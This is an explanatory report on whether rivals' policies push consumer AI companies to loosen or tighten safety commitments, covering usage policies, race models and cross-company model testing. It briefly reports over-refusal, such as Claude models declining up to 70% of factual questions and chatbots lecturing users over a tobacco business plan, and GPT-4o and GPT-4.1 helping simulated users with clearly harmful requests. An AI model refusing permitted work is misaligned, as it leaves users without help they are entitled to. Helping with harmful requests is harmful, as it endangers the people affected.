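# Competitive pressure and safety commitments in consumer AI products: do rivals' policies change what companies do?

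## What is a safety commitment in a consumer AI product, and what would show that a rival changed it?

A safety commitment is a rule, published or internal, that limits what a consumer AI product such as a chatbot, companion app or image generator will do or who may use it, or that sets how much testing a new version needs before release. Examples include OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for real-money gambling and a company's promise to hold back a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Companies often rewrite these rules while competing for the same users, so people often suspect that a company drops a rule because a rival never had one (a race to the bottom, if others follow) or adopts one because a rival went first (a race to the top).

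Experts take the downward version seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 specialists. In a Delphi study, panel members give ratings, read one another's reasons and then rate again. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, and the panel gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. However, the definition covers races between states as well as companies, and the ratings measure experts' concern, not whether any company changed a rule because of another.

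### Where a company can tighten or loosen

The usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with a product, is the layer they are most likely to have clicked past. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit impersonation, unlicensed legal or medical advice tools and academic dishonesty, among other things. A student who hands in an exam essay written by ChatGPT has broken the policy, even if the model did not refuse the request.

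Written model-behaviour rules apply to the model rather than the customer. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that some of it is hard rules that no user or developer can override (no help with making a bomb), but most of it is defaults that they can override (a user who asks for a rude roast should get one). In one worked example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it would break the rule by first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

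A product's behaviour can differ from the company's written policy. Companies train models to refuse all or part of some requests, and they add filters, which are separate programs that block requests or answers. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain lock-picking to someone locked out of their own shed. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Model Spec and can even teach behaviour that contradicts it. So a company can loosen its refusals without editing any document, and editing a document can leave the product mostly unchanged.

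Age limits determine which version of a product a user gets. A chatbot should refuse a fifteen-year-old who asks for sexual role-play, but it might not refuse an adult. The much-discussed "adult mode" for ChatGPT falls under this kind of commitment. Testing before release is less visible. A company chooses how many weeks its staff and outside testers have to try, for example, to get dangerous medical advice from a new voice assistant. It also chooses how much of the result to publish in a system card, the report that accompanies a model.

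The last kind of commitment is the safety framework, a published document that explains how the company tests for severe risks and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. If tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, for example, the framework might require stronger safeguards before launch. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, have included competitor clauses in their frameworks, which make the company's duties depend on what rivals do.

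A change at one layer can offset a change at another. According to its changelog, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications in October 2022. In November it dropped the registration requirement too, and moved to automated and manual monitoring for violations. These changes reduced checking beforehand and may have increased it afterwards, but the changelog doesn't show whether total checking rose or fell.

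A rule in a usage policy can serve commercial interests as well as safety. OpenAI now explicitly bans using its models' output to train substitutes for its products. Its stated reason is that such training can copy a model's capabilities without its safeguards, but the ban also protects OpenAI from competitors.

### The market these companies compete in

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 people and found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. Roughly a quarter of adults used them to make or edit images or videos, 10% used them for emotional support, and 4% used them for companionship. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June and determined which assistant each relied on for most tasks.

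| Product | US adults who ever use it (Pew Research Center) | US AI users who rely on it most (Zou) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 44% | 58% |
| Gemini (Google) | 24% | 25% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 17% | 4% |
| Meta AI (Meta) | 14% | 0.6% |
| Grok (xAI) | 8% | 2% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6% | 7% |
| Character.ai | 3% | not covered |

Whether ChatGPT is losing ground depends on what one counts. Sensor Tower (2026), a firm that tracks app use, reported that ChatGPT's share of users worldwide fell below half for the first time in March 2026. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) puts that share at 46.4% by the end of May, with Gemini at 27.7%. But EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had an estimated four-fifths or more of sessions on six chatbots in September. Anyone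 who argues that competitive pressure rose at a certain date and caused a rule to change has to say which of these figures the company was looking at.

A laxer rival is only a threat if users can easily get to it. Most of these products have a free tier, so trying another one costs nothing, and Zou found that four in five users had done so. But only 43% gave different tasks to different assistants, and even fewer people regularly use several. In *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), the app-data firm Apptopia reports that 86% of American users regularly used just one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, counting only apps a person opened at least five times in a month. In *Gen AI Chatbots*, Blacker (2026) had earlier counted apps opened even once and found that about 20% of users had two or more. Both figures cover only phone apps, so somebody with ChatGPT on the phone and Claude in a browser at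 work would probably be counted as using one chatbot. The 170 active users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) averaged 2.83 platforms each, but that is a small sample.

People seem to stay with a chatbot partly because starting again with another takes effort. One interviewee in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for hobbies because it already knew about their passion for birds, and teaching Claude the same would have been "just too annoying". Apptopia also looked at people who downloaded a second chatbot, in four pairings of products. In three of them, users then spent more time with the old one. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. Trying a second chatbot is easy, but leaving the first is less common, so a company could find these figures either alarming or reassuring.

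Most users pay nothing. In early 2026, a little over 5% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users were subscribers, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*. Zou found that 32% of ChatGPT users had a paid plan, but that figure comes from an American online panel and includes plans provided by an employer or school. Sensor Tower expected in-app purchases in AI apps to pass $4 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026.

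Advertising is the newer source of income. OpenAI has tested labelled ads below the answers in its free and Go tiers in the United States, The Keyword reported, and OpenAI's *Terms & policies* now include terms for ad tools, merchant feeds and a wallet. This matters for safety rules because a free user who sees ads can bring in more money with each further message, whereas a subscriber pays the same fee however long the conversation runs. In the Model Spec, OpenAI undertakes to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A rival whose product kept users talking longer would make that commitment harder to keep.

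### Erosion and correction

Loosening a rule does not always cause harm. Models often refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. If a company stops its chatbot from lecturing people who want a business plan for a tobacco shop, it endangers nobody, because such plans are already easy to find. This report calls a loosening a correction if it only removes over-refusals, and erosion if it allows harm that the old rule prevented.

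Companies naturally describe their own changes as corrections. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, when OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025 to let the model discuss more controversial subjects, it argued that refusing to discuss a topic is itself a kind of agenda. That may well be right. But OpenAI also says it updates its usage policies to keep rules from being "overly restrictive" or to protect users better, which covers both loosening and tightening them, and in many changelog entries it says little more than that it has made something clearer.

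A better check is to run two fixed sets of requests through the product before and after the change, one harmful and one that only looks harmful. If the product then answers more of the harmless requests but no more of the harmful ones, the change was a correction. I expect it will usually answer somewhat more of both, and then somebody has to weigh the extra harm against the benefit of fewer needless refusals.

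None of this shows whether a rival was involved. If one company allows something for a year and no scandal follows, its competitors may conclude that their own ban was pointless and drop it. That change would be a correction caused by a rival. A company can also erode a rule for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

### What would count as evidence

In a hypothetical case, two companies, Alder and Birch, sell image generators that refuse to draw living politicians. Birch begins to allow such pictures in March, and Alder does the same in May. Did Birch's change cause Alder's?

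The order of events is the weakest grade of evidence. It is also the kind that outsiders nearly always have. Its trouble is confounders, other causes that could explain a change that looks like a response to a rival. There are five main ones:

- Law and lawsuits. Perhaps a court ruled in April that satirical pictures of politicians are lawful. OpenAI put down its policy update of January 2025 to a need to clarify "prohibitions under applicable laws".
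- Politics. A new government may have begun to attack AI companies as censors. One of the three goals at the head of the Model Spec is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", a phrase with room for a good deal of politics.
- Investors. Alder may be about to sell shares and want growth whatever Birch does. This one is slippery, because investors watch rivals too: Fortune (2026) observed that a further fall in ChatGPT's consumer share could complicate OpenAI's plans to go public. If Alder's investors are pressing *because* Birch is gaining, then Birch is the cause after all, and the investors are merely the channel.
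- Technical improvement. Alder may have built a detector for deceptive pictures and no longer need a blanket ban. OpenAI used to instruct its models to show their work on hard calculations; newer ones learn to do so in training.
- Learning that the rule was misjudged. Alder's staff may have looked through the refused requests and found mostly birthday cards and school projects.

Several of these reach every company at once, so that two firms can move in step without either looking at the other.

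A public statement that names rivals is somewhat better evidence. If Alder's chief executive writes that users can already make these pictures with Birch, we know that Alder was aware of Birch and was willing to give it as a reason. But a company can also use "everyone else does it" as an excuse for something it wanted to do anyway. Silence about rivals is no more reliable as evidence. OpenAI lists what drives most updates to the Model Spec: public feedback, problems that staff find, changes in higher-level policy, and new capabilities and products. The list doesn't include rivals, but a company that did respond to rivals would have little reason to include them.

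Some evidence suggests that the labels on such documents are a poor guide to their contents. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) reviewed OpenAI's publications up to July 2025 and found that only 7 of the 52 research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety" used the word "ethics" in the body text. They studied vocabulary, not conduct, so their finding only supports caution about company language.

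Internal documents and testimony are stronger evidence, since people writing to colleagues have less reason to please an audience. An April memo in which Alder's product managers report that users are leaving for Birch, and propose dropping the ban for that reason, would be strong evidence that competition influenced the decision. It could still mislead, because staff sometimes collect arguments for a decision their boss has already made, and lawyers choose which documents to present in a lawsuit based on what helps their side.

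A comparison with a company not exposed to the same rival gives even stronger evidence. Cedar sells a similar image generator in a country where Birch does not operate, and it began with the same ban. Suppose a researcher sends both products the same requests for pictures of politicians before March and after May. Alder's refusals fall 60 points, from 80% to 20%, while Cedar's fall 15 points, from 80% to 65%. Whatever caused Cedar's drop presumably affected Alder too, so the estimate of Birch's effect is 60 − 15 = 45 points. The method assumes that the two companies would have changed by the same amount if Birch had changed nothing. This is a strong assumption, because the April court ruling might apply in only one of the countries, and the whole market has perhaps seven sizeable products, most of them exposed to one another.

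Unlike the order of events, the comparison can reveal a rule that a company never made. Suppose a scandal over faked pictures leads Cedar to tighten its rules, but Alder, which competes closely with Birch, does not change its own. Competition from Birch may have prevented a change, and Alder's changelog would not show this.

The best evidence comes from random or near-random variation in what rivals do. In an experiment, researchers can randomly choose which participants hear that a competitor has relaxed its rules. Outside the laboratory, they have to find variation that arose by chance. For example, Birch might enter twenty countries in an order that depends only on a payment processor's backlog, while Alder sets its image rules country by country. If Alder drops the ban first in the countries Birch enters first, lawsuits, elections and investors are poor explanations, because they should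 be unrelated to the backlog.

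## Why might competition lower safety, and when might it raise it?

Near-random variation of that kind is rare, so most research on how competition affects safety has relied on mathematical models. Researchers can use a model to work out the conditions under which a rival would lead a company to change a rule, then check whether the chatbot market meets them. The model can't show that a rival actually caused such a change.

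The models' conclusions differ mostly because of their assumptions about what a company gives up to make its product safer. In a race, safety work takes time and the slower company loses, whereas in an ordinary market it costs money, which customers may be willing to pay.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

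A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much the team minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For a company, enmity doesn't have to involve dislike. If coming second is worth 70% as much as coming first, e is 0.3.

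Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Its AI would then work with probability of about s − D, so that is its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader therefore pays only if

s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

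So the leader can maintain a safety level of at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

For example, if D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If it chose 0.6, the laggard could win with a safety level of 0.4 and get a payoff of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind. If the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard gets 0.2 either way, so it gains nothing by undercutting. If e rises to 1, the leader's limit falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80% although neither team's capability has changed. A leader with no rival would choose 1, and there would be no disaster.

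In this example the laggard never wins or releases anything, but the leader still lowers its safety because the laggard might. A company may likewise weaken a commitment because of what it expects a rival to do. Anyone who looks for evidence in the order of events would then find no earlier change by the rival.

The model's assumption that safety slows a team down is truer of some commitments than others. Testing a product for six weeks before launch delays it by six weeks. A rule against sexual role-play takes little time to write, and its main disadvantage for the company is probably the loss of users who wanted the role-play.

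### Does it help to know how rivals are doing?

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. They compared three cases: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. In each case they draw capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

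| Teams and settings | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the settings. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. That is unlikely when μ is high, so private knowledge is safer in the first row. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but if capabilities are private and μ is high enough, more teams can lower it by making a weak winner less likely.

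In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A team's chance of winning now depends on the size of its lead and on a number m, the "decisiveness" of the race:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m = 1 and 88% of the time if m = 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches min(1, D/e), the older model's result, so the older model is a special case of the newer one.

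This changes the conclusion about how information affects danger. In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m, the decisiveness of the race, was above about 6. In less decisive races, cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning, and teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The older result about ignorance mostly holds. A team that doesn't know even its own capability is never more dangerous than one that does.

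The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of private information. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of this buildup. A company that hears its rival has dropped a safety test may be in a similar position to the Air Force, since it often can't check.

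Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a version in which the loser can release its technology. This raises the risk, because a team's own precautions slow it just as much, while overall safety depends partly on the other team. This version fits chatbots better, since the company in third place also releases its product. A weaker rival isn't always a threat, though. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a laggard that isn't very capable uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

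### When can rivals keep to a rule?

Armstrong's teams have one chance to choose and no way to make an agreement. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when companies would keep to a safety standard even though each could gain by dropping it. All three authors were at OpenAI at the time. In their model, a company gets a if both companies keep the standard, b if it alone keeps it, c if it alone drops it, and d if both drop it. If p is the probability that the rival keeps it, then keeping it is worthwhile when

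pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

The paper's five conditions for cooperation come from this formula. Cooperation is more likely if companies trust one another (high p), if they gain a lot when everyone is careful (high a), if a company loses little by being the only careful one (b not too low) and gains little by being the only careless one (low c), and if everyone suffers when no one is careful (low d).

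Suppose a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, and the company thinks its rival will keep the standard with probability p. Keeping the standard is worth 3p and dropping it is worth 3p + 1, so the company drops it whatever p is. Now suppose users punish a company that drops a standard its rival has kept, which lowers c from 4 to 2. Dropping it is then worth only p + 1, and the company should keep it if p is more than 50%. Promises between the companies, which would have been useless before this change, could now help by raising p.

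Cooperation is easier when companies meet repeatedly, because a company that drops a standard can expect its rival to retaliate later. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model oversimplifies. In practice, companies can be careful to different degrees, they can lower their standards without meaning to, and a rival may be unable to tell whether they have.

The authors also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make selling unsafe drugs expensive. If so, competition causes a race to the bottom only when careless companies don't have to pay for the damage they cause.

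Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model companies that imitate whoever is doing well. Safe companies work at speed 1. Unsafe ones work at a higher speed s, but have a probability p of a setback in which they lose everything. (Here s is speed, not safety.) Suppose the prize for finishing first is much larger than any income along the way. Measured in units of the prize per round, the payoffs are roughly:

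- two safe companies get 1/2 each
- two unsafe companies get (1 − p)s/2 each
- an unsafe company facing a safe one gets (1 − p)s, and the safe one gets nothing.

Two companies are better off both safe than both unsafe when p > 1 − 1/s, where p is the risk from cutting corners and s is how many times as fast it makes a company. But imitation favours safety only if safe companies do better on average than unsafe ones when half their opponents are safe and half are unsafe, which requires p > 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. At a risk of 0.6, two safe companies get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get 0.3 each. But an unsafe company facing a safe one gets 0.6, so others copy it until all are unsafe and worse off than when they started. More competitors make this dilemma more common, because a single unsafe company can beat all the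 safe ones.

Safe companies usually win, however, if the final prize is far away and companies depend mainly on what they earn each round, especially if others are likely to discover unsafe behaviour. In some of these cases, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk because companies would earn more by being less cautious. But they measure social welfare as the average payoff of the companies in the race, which leaves out harm to the public, so I wouldn't take this as a reason to relax rules that protect the public.

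Later models in this line vary the companies and their strategies. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) shows that the outcome also depends on how much influence each company has and whom it competes with. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds companies that start out unsafe and then copy their opponent. When imitation is strong, this strategy does best at a maximum risk of 60%. Always being unsafe does best at 10%, and starting out safe and then copying does best at 90%. Participants in its experiment also tended to act unsafely after an opponent had.

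### What will users pay for?

In a consumer market, users choose between products, and their choices can raise or lower safety. Race models omit these choices and include users only as part of the prize.

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence showed that a monopoly chooses quality to suit its marginal customer, the one who is only just willing to buy. Suppose that checking a chatbot's medical answers costs $1 a month per subscriber. The average subscriber would pay $3 for the checks, but those close to cancelling find them annoying and would pay nothing. If the company adds the checks and raises its price by $1, it loses those subscribers. It may therefore leave the checks out, even though subscribers as a group would gain from them. If the subscribers close to cancelling are instead worried parents, the company may add more checks than the average subscriber wants. Competition gives people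 somewhere else to go, so its effect on safety depends on which users would switch to a rival, and why.

Some of the harm falls on people who aren't customers, which economists call an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. Similarly, when an image generator refuses to make a fake nude of a user's classmate, the refusal benefits the classmate, who didn't choose the product. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing this kind of harm even if they have no rivals.

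Competition can make companies less willing to refuse harmful requests. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a harmful picture of a classmate. If only one company sells image generators, its refusal probably prevents the picture from being made. If a rival will make the picture, the refusal prevents much less harm but still loses a customer, so even a company that cares about the classmate has less reason to refuse. But refusing prevents more harm than this argument suggests, because some people won't look for another generator, and each company that refuses makes the picture harder to get.

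Competition for attention can also make a product worse for its own users. In *Addictive Platforms* (2022), Ichihashi and Kim model platforms that choose how addictive to be. A more addictive platform is less pleasant to join but makes people who have joined want to spend more time there. Culverhouse, in an article from Kim's business school (*How Does Competition Interact with Addictive Social Media Platforms and Their Users?*), gives intrusive notifications as an example of holding people's attention at the expense of quality.

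In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competition makes platforms more addictive when people have little attention to spare. A platform with no rivals gets whatever attention people have, so it has little reason to annoy them by making its service more addictive. When there are two platforms, each can gain by becoming more addictive and taking time from the other. Limiting how long people can use a platform, or letting it charge a fee, may make it less addictive.

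This probably applies more to companion apps than to chatbots for work. Several companion apps may compete for a user's time in the evening, whereas someone who wants a spreadsheet formula will prefer the chatbot that provides it fastest. As chatbot companies begin to sell advertising, more of their products may come to resemble the platforms in this model.

### The case that competition raises safety

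According to the economics of product safety, market pressure can also make products safer. Askell and colleagues explain that if customers can tell which products are dangerous, they avoid them or pay less for them. A dangerous product also damages its maker's reputation and can lead to lawsuits or new regulation. A company that expects to be in business for a long time has good reasons to avoid these outcomes, and it has another if a rival offers a safer product.

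Competition raises safety best when customers can tell how safe a product is. A parent can check whether a chatbot has parental controls, but hardly any customer can check whether the company looked hard enough for ways to make it help with a biological weapon. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor way to judge safety if an accident might be a catastrophe. Companies can also be wrong about their own products, and a company that overestimates how safe its product is will spend too little on safety, however much its customers care.

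Businesses that buy AI models may be more demanding about safety than consumers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which one company provides a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer service chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety and negotiates its fees. Each agency can then pay for further safety training before it competes for customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost.

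A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which helps it take business from its rivals. Because part of this gain comes at the rivals' expense, agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. For example, if five agencies offer fairly similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the amount of safety data halves the number of avoidable accidents, Tsoy's formulas give about 1.5 times as much safety as the industry would choose if it acted as one.

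With the same settings, though, going from two agencies to five lowers the safety level by about 17%, unless the provider does most of the safety training itself. The agencies still try to outdo one another, but each earns less and gains less from preventing accidents. So competition raises safety here compared with coordination between the firms, but not compared with a market that has fewer of them.

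The provider may also spend too little on safety, because its fees don't capture all the benefit that the agencies get from a safer AI model. Tsoy assumes that safety training never makes the AI less useful, for example through over-refusal, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The analysis includes only one provider, so we can't use it to work out what OpenAI would do if Google weakened a safeguard. It gives some reason to think that business customers may push for fewer embarrassing mistakes, but little insight into bigger dangers.

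A legal minimum for safety can make matters worse in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models one provider and one firm that adapts the provider's technology. If the minimum is weak, the provider may lower its safety to that level even though it would have chosen a higher one without the law. Tsoy's model, which uses different costs and includes competition between the firms, doesn't produce this effect.

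*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that several untrustworthy providers can together do the job of a trustworthy one, provided that the user's interests are roughly a weighted average of the providers' interests. Suppose one shopping assistant favours expensive products because its maker earns a commission, and another favours cheap ones because its maker sells them. The interests of a user who wants good value lie between the two, and under the model's conditions that user can do as well by consulting both as by consulting an unbiased assistant.

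The same condition shows where competition would fail. If every company earns more from longer conversations, the interests of a user who wants a short one don't lie between the companies' interests, and adding another company with the same incentive doesn't help. The analysis covers only what users want, so it leaves out the classmate in the fake picture. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result to many different users. The result holds if companies can tailor their models to each user, but under the same condition it can fail if everyone gets the same model. The paper constructs a case of this failure in which users gain nothing worthwhile from the models.

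### How well do the models fit chatbots?

The most obvious difference between the chatbot market and Armstrong's race is that the market has no single winner. The active users surveyed in *Beyond Benchmarks* were about equally satisfied with the leading platforms, which suggests that several companies can do well at once. If so, e is lower than in a winner-take-all race. With a lead of 0.2, lowering e from 1 to 0.3 raises the level of safety that the leader can maintain from 0.2 to 0.67.

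A chatbot scandal also differs from the disaster in Armstrong's model, which leaves everyone with nothing. The scandal mainly hurts the company responsible, and may even send users to its rivals. Suppose the laggard gets 0.2 instead of 0 when the leader fails, while the other numbers stay at D = 0.2 and e = 0.5. By staying behind, the laggard now expects 0.5s + 0.2(1 − s), so undercutting pays only if s is above 0.57. The leader can therefore raise its safety above the original 0.4 without giving the laggard a reason to undercut it. This doesn't apply to a catastrophe that hurts everyone, or to a scandal that makes people distrust all chatbots.

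Companies also release models repeatedly, so one that loses a month to testing can try to make it up with its next model. Askell and colleagues call this a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead with no finish line. They point out that being first may not be an advantage, since later companies can learn from the first one's research. But when companies are close together, each still has a reason to hurry. Repeated releases let companies reward one another for keeping a standard, but also give them many chances to lower it a little.

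I expect competition to affect some commitments much more than others. Testing for severe risks before release looks the most vulnerable, because it takes time, users can't see it, and much of the harm it prevents would fall on other people. Parental controls look less vulnerable, since parents can compare them and may choose a product because of them. Competition could improve or weaken refusal policies, because a company with a laxer rival might stop refusing harmless requests or start fulfilling harmful ones.

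This comparison assumes that the market stays roughly as it is. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could give one company a lead that the others can't close. Lawsuits and unhappy customers would then come too late to influence its decisions, and the companies would be back in something like Armstrong's race, with one chance to get it right. A company that expects this to happen soon may cut corners on safety now, even if it sells an ordinary chatbot in a market with room for many rivals.

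## How much can a company know about its rivals' rules?

A company usually knows some of its rivals' safety rules and has to guess at the rest, whereas in the race models it either knows how its rivals are doing or has to guess. A Google employee can read Anthropic's usage policy in ten minutes and put a thousand awkward questions to Claude in an afternoon, but can't see the instructions Anthropic gave the people who trained Claude or the test results that led it to release the model. This limits how rivals can influence one another, because a company can only respond to a rule it knows about, or thinks it knows about.

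### Reading what rivals publish

The easiest way to watch a rival is to read its documents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. All 13 published the permitted and prohibited uses of their models, their terms of use and a log of changes. Old versions are easy to find too, because the Internet Archive keeps copies of web pages. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan et al., 2025) used that archive to collect 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies and more than 3,000 edits between them.

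Tao and colleagues also found signs that companies read one another's policies closely. In March 2023, Anthropic's privacy policy had a passage on what the company does when a user reports that Claude got something wrong. xAI's policy of October 2024 has nearly the same passage, with "Grok" in place of "Claude" and "Output" in place of "Result". Alibaba's policy has a similar overlap. Tao and colleagues say only that xAI and Alibaba may have borrowed from Anthropic, since lawyers also work from shared templates. A privacy policy isn't a safety commitment, but the people who write usage policies probably look at competitors' versions too.

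Reading everything that rivals publish used to take a lot of staff time. In 2025, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information on six of the companies alongside their own researchers. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed for 13 of the 100 questions, and missed material they had found for 8. People still had to discard its irrelevant finds. The agent's model is now well out of date, so a company today could probably have software check every rival's policies each morning.

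These documents give a company's written rules. A system card adds some test results, but the company chooses which ones to publish. A rival has to try the product to find out what it actually does.

### Testing rivals' products

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal documents about contractors Google paid to rate Gemini's answers. According to Techzine, the contractors had begun to see references to Claude in the platform where they compared Gemini with other models. They had up to 30 minutes per prompt to judge which answer was better on criteria such as truthfulness and comprehensiveness. Digital Watch's *Google tests Gemini AI against Anthropic’s Claude* adds that Claude sometimes refused prompts as unsafe when Gemini did not.

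Google therefore had a way to see, prompt by prompt, where a competitor was stricter. The reports don't establish what Google did with this information. A refusal presumably scores badly for comprehensiveness, so these ratings could lead Gemini to answer more prompts, or fewer if raters marked its answers as unsafe. A Google DeepMind spokesperson confirmed that the company compares models but denied that it trains Gemini on Claude, according to The Decoder's *Google pits its Gemini AI against Anthropic's Claude in internal benchmarking tests*.

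OpenAI has tested Claude too. It connected Claude to its internal tools through the API, which lets developers send requests to a model from their own software. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says OpenAI compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing, and prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. An API makes such comparisons much easier because a program can send the same thousand prompts to both models and count the refusals.

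On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) explains that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service", train competing models or reverse engineer the service. OpenAI replied that companies routinely evaluate one another's systems "to benchmark progress and improve safety". Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but according to The Decoder, it didn't make clear whether OpenAI would qualify.

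So terms like these are meant to stop a company from copying a rival's model, and they don't prevent it from finding out what that model refuses. But if OpenAI noticed that Claude handles a certain question about self-harm better than ChatGPT does, and trained ChatGPT to respond in a similar way, it would be hard to say whether that was a safety evaluation or building a competing product. In practice, the company that owns the model decides, and it can cut off access before any copying has happened. Anthropic had already withdrawn most of its models from the coding tool Windsurf in June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. A company that loses API access can still have somebody type questions into the ordinary app, but that is slow.

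Companies can also agree to test each other. Later in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published evaluations of each other's models, for which both had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models themselves. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy, apparently to avoid giving wrong answers. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it had expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Each company learned more about the other's models than it could have from an ordinary account. But because some safeguards were relaxed, the tests couldn't show how the finished products would have responded to the public.

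### Comparisons that companies publish

Companies sometimes name their rivals when they announce results. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that the model gave answers with a strong political lean about as often as Grok did, and half as often as Meta's previous model. It also said that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7%. The comparison with Grok shows that Meta had measured Grok's political answers and thought the result would impress people, but not that Grok was the reason for the change.

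In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness that covered six models. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an argument for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans', and a model did well if it put equal effort into both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used Claude to grade the answers and checked the results with other graders, including GPT-5. It also released the test so the other companies could run it.

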